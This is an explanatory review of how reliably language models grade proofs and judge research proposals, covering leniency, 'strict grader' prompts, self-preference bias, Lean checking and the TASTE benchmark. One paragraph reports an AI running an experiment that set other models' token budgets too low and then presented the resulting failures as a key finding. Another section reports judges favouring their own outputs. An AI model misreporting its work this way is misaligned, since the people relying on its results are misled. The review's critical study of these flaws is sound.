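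A constant bias doesn't lower the correlation. If a grader added exactly one point to every mark, the plotted marks would still lie on a straight line. Somers' D is also unaffected by a constant bias, but it compares individual chains, so errors on different chains can't cancel out before the comparison.

The correlation also depends on how much the models differ. In the same example, if the true averages had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, the correlation would fall to about 0.85. This may partly explain why ProofAutoGrader's correlation on the advanced problems dropped to 0.87 when the researchers tested it on 170 internal models, which they had developed while working towards a gold-medal score at the IMO. Versions of one system are likely to be closer in ability than 14 models from different companies. A developer choosing between two such versions needs the grader to detect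 these small differences.

The researchers recommend using ProofAutoGrader alongside human checks when individual marks must be accurate. They add that it may detect subtle details that human markers miss, so a disagreement isn't always an error by ProofAutoGrader.

Agreement can also change with the system that wrote the proofs. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a method for getting better proofs from existing models, warns that ProofAutoGrader can be less accurate on AI-written work. The researchers therefore had IMO medallists, problem writers and mathematicians mark the proofs from one full run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro, without seeing the automatic marks. The human and automatic marks were highly consistent. Other systems had shown larger gaps between the two, so a check on one system's proofs doesn't show that the grader is accurate on another's.

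### Leniency, strictness and style

Prompted graders are often too lenient, as GPT-4 was in 2023 and as weaker models were on Hard2Verify. Telling a model to be strict can do more harm than the leniency it is meant to correct. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested 171 combinations of models and prompts on a computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken and two people had marked. The best combination had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35. Adding a short "strict grader" preamble raised the average error to 8 marks or more for 14 of 17 open models, and three models stopped grading altogether.

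The researchers traced the damage to two sentences that told the model to withhold credit. One of them, "never give partial credit", was enough to make two of the three models they examined stop grading. SocREval's agreement with experts had hardly changed when He and colleagues paraphrased its prompt. The results are compatible because, unlike a paraphrase, "never give partial credit" replaces the marking standard. Extra training on about 3,900 marked answers almost removed the damage in five small models.

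The best combination's 1.64 is smaller than the average difference of 2.61 marks between the two human graders, but this may not mean that it marks better than a person. If the researchers measured the model against the average of the two human marks, that target was easier to match, because averaging cancels some of the graders' errors. Each grader was only about 1.3 marks from that average.

A grader can also give too much weight to how an answer reads. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that models' marks depended more on surface features of the writing than human marks did. This is a particular danger with proofs, because a model can write a false argument as fluently and confidently as a sound one. All the models bunched their marks towards the middle of the scale. On proofs, this would give weak attempts too much credit and complete ones too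 little, without changing their order.

The models in that study made the same errors, so averaging their marks would not remove those errors. Agreement with human markers also varied with the model, the prompt and the university. The researchers advise institutions to test a grader on their own assignments and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

A stated final answer can also sway a grader, as it seems to sway some process reward models. This is less likely on problems that ask only for a proof, but many olympiad problems ask for both a value and a proof that it is right. For these, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* prompts the grader to accept only the reference's final value, but any valid route to it. The rule catches wrong values, but the grader could still reward a correct value that the proof doesn't support.

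### Preference for its own work

A grader may rank its own responses first because it is biased or because they are the best. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) points out that earlier studies could hardly distinguish these two explanations, because they used conversation and summaries, which have no objective standard of quality. One solution is to use problems whose correct answers can show which response was better.

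*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compares different judges' rankings of the same medical answer. If a model ranks its own answer first and outside models rank it third on average, the two-place difference can't be due to the answer's quality, because the answer is the same. Every judge in the study ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for the order of the answers and how generous each judge was.

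Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the bias. The judges therefore seem to favour answers like their own, even when the names are hidden. The researchers also cite evidence that self-preference persists even with fully objective rubrics, so a good marking scheme may not eliminate it.

The bias varies from model to model. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated statistically that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own work higher than it deserved. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own work too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. A grader may therefore still be biased when it is a different model from the one it grades, if both come from the same company.

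One possible cause is familiarity, since models may prefer text they find easy to predict. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests this by recording how probable each response is according to the judge, then checking how much the preference for the judge's own family changes after accounting for this probability. The judges never score their own responses, so any preference they show is for related models.

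Models can also overlook faults in their own research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a group that studies progress in AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This is a failure to check its own work rather than a preference for it, but if a model also ranked its own weaker work above a person's, it would have no reason to revise it.

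Proofs leave room for self-preference, since the experts in IMProofBench agreed on faulty logic only two thirds of the time. The effect might be weaker than on other tasks, because taste matters less to whether an argument is valid. When a developer uses copies of the same model to write and mark proofs, human marks on a sample would show whether the model's marks are too high.

### Proofs that a computer can check

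Formal proof checking avoids these biases because no one has to form an opinion of the proof. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean. A small program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions, or theorems that have already passed the same check. It either accepts or rejects the whole proof, and the result is the same every time. Style doesn't affect the result, and researchers don't need expert marks to measure the checker's accuracy.

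Formal checking also applies a different standard from human marking. A proof with the right idea and a trivial gap might get 6 out of 7 from an olympiad marker, but Lean would reject it until someone filled the gap. Lean also can't check a proof written in ordinary prose, even a correct one, until a person or a model translates it into Lean code.

The translation of the theorem has to be faithful. Lean would accept a proof that 24 − (4 + 6) = 14, because the statement is true. In the water chain, the model made its mistake earlier, when it turned the problem into a calculation and left out one girl. Lean cannot detect this, because it never receives the original problem.

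Errors in more advanced statements can be harder to see. If the translator defines a property so strictly that no number has it, Lean will accept any claim about "all numbers with this property". Lean's conventions can also give a formula a different meaning than it has on paper. For example, 3 − 5 is 0 in Lean's arithmetic for natural numbers. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, which can run to thousands of lines.

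### Judging research proposals

No program can check whether a research idea is worth pursuing, so tests of research judgement use experts' opinions as the standard. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, each labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. It tests whether a model can recognise a flawed method before anyone spends time and computing power on it. But reviewers normally see the finished paper, so their scores may partly reflect how well the researchers carried out the idea.

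In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four readers, who discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them.

At first, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only scores given after the discussion in which the researcher had strong confidence. It reached 83% when the two scores also had to be at least two points apart, but only 18 pairs of proposals on the same question met that condition.

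Transcripts of the discussions show why agreement was low. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily correct. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. More discussion may not resolve disagreements about expectations or weighting, and there may be no correct weighting for a model to learn.

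The final test has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, all with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points. The correct answer for each pair is one researcher's preference. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues used scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. These scores agreed with the correct answer on 77% of the 85 pairs that didn't produce a tie. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures are for unusually clear cases, so they overstate how often researchers agree about proposals in general.

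The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the answers 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is probably real, with a rough 95% interval from 4 to 30 points. The true uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

The sample is too small to show that Fable 5 is better than the other models, or even clearly better than chance. If 19 models judged independently of the experts and of one another, the best would be expected to score about 60% by luck. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 has real skill, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning. Its score also rose with more reasoning when it scored one proposal at a time, from 46% to 58%. But these results all come from the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent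 confirmation.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies only about 23% on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models often chose the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' scores on these pairs by 17 points. Some of the low scores may therefore come from this bias towards direct answers rather than from poor judgement of research.

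Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Giving the models examples of the experts' choices helped some but not others. The models' explanations showed that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. This would help them predict that researcher's choices without teaching them to recognise a good proposal.

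In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that neither the experts nor Fable 5 had the resources to form a considered opinion. The experts spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The objection seems fair. The test measures how well a model predicts experts' quick judgements, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones produce useful results.

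Strong general ability doesn't seem to make a model agree with the experts on this test. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so a score slightly below 50% isn't evidence that a model tends to pick the worse proposals. Narrowing the margin of error to 3 points would take more than 1,000 independent pairs.
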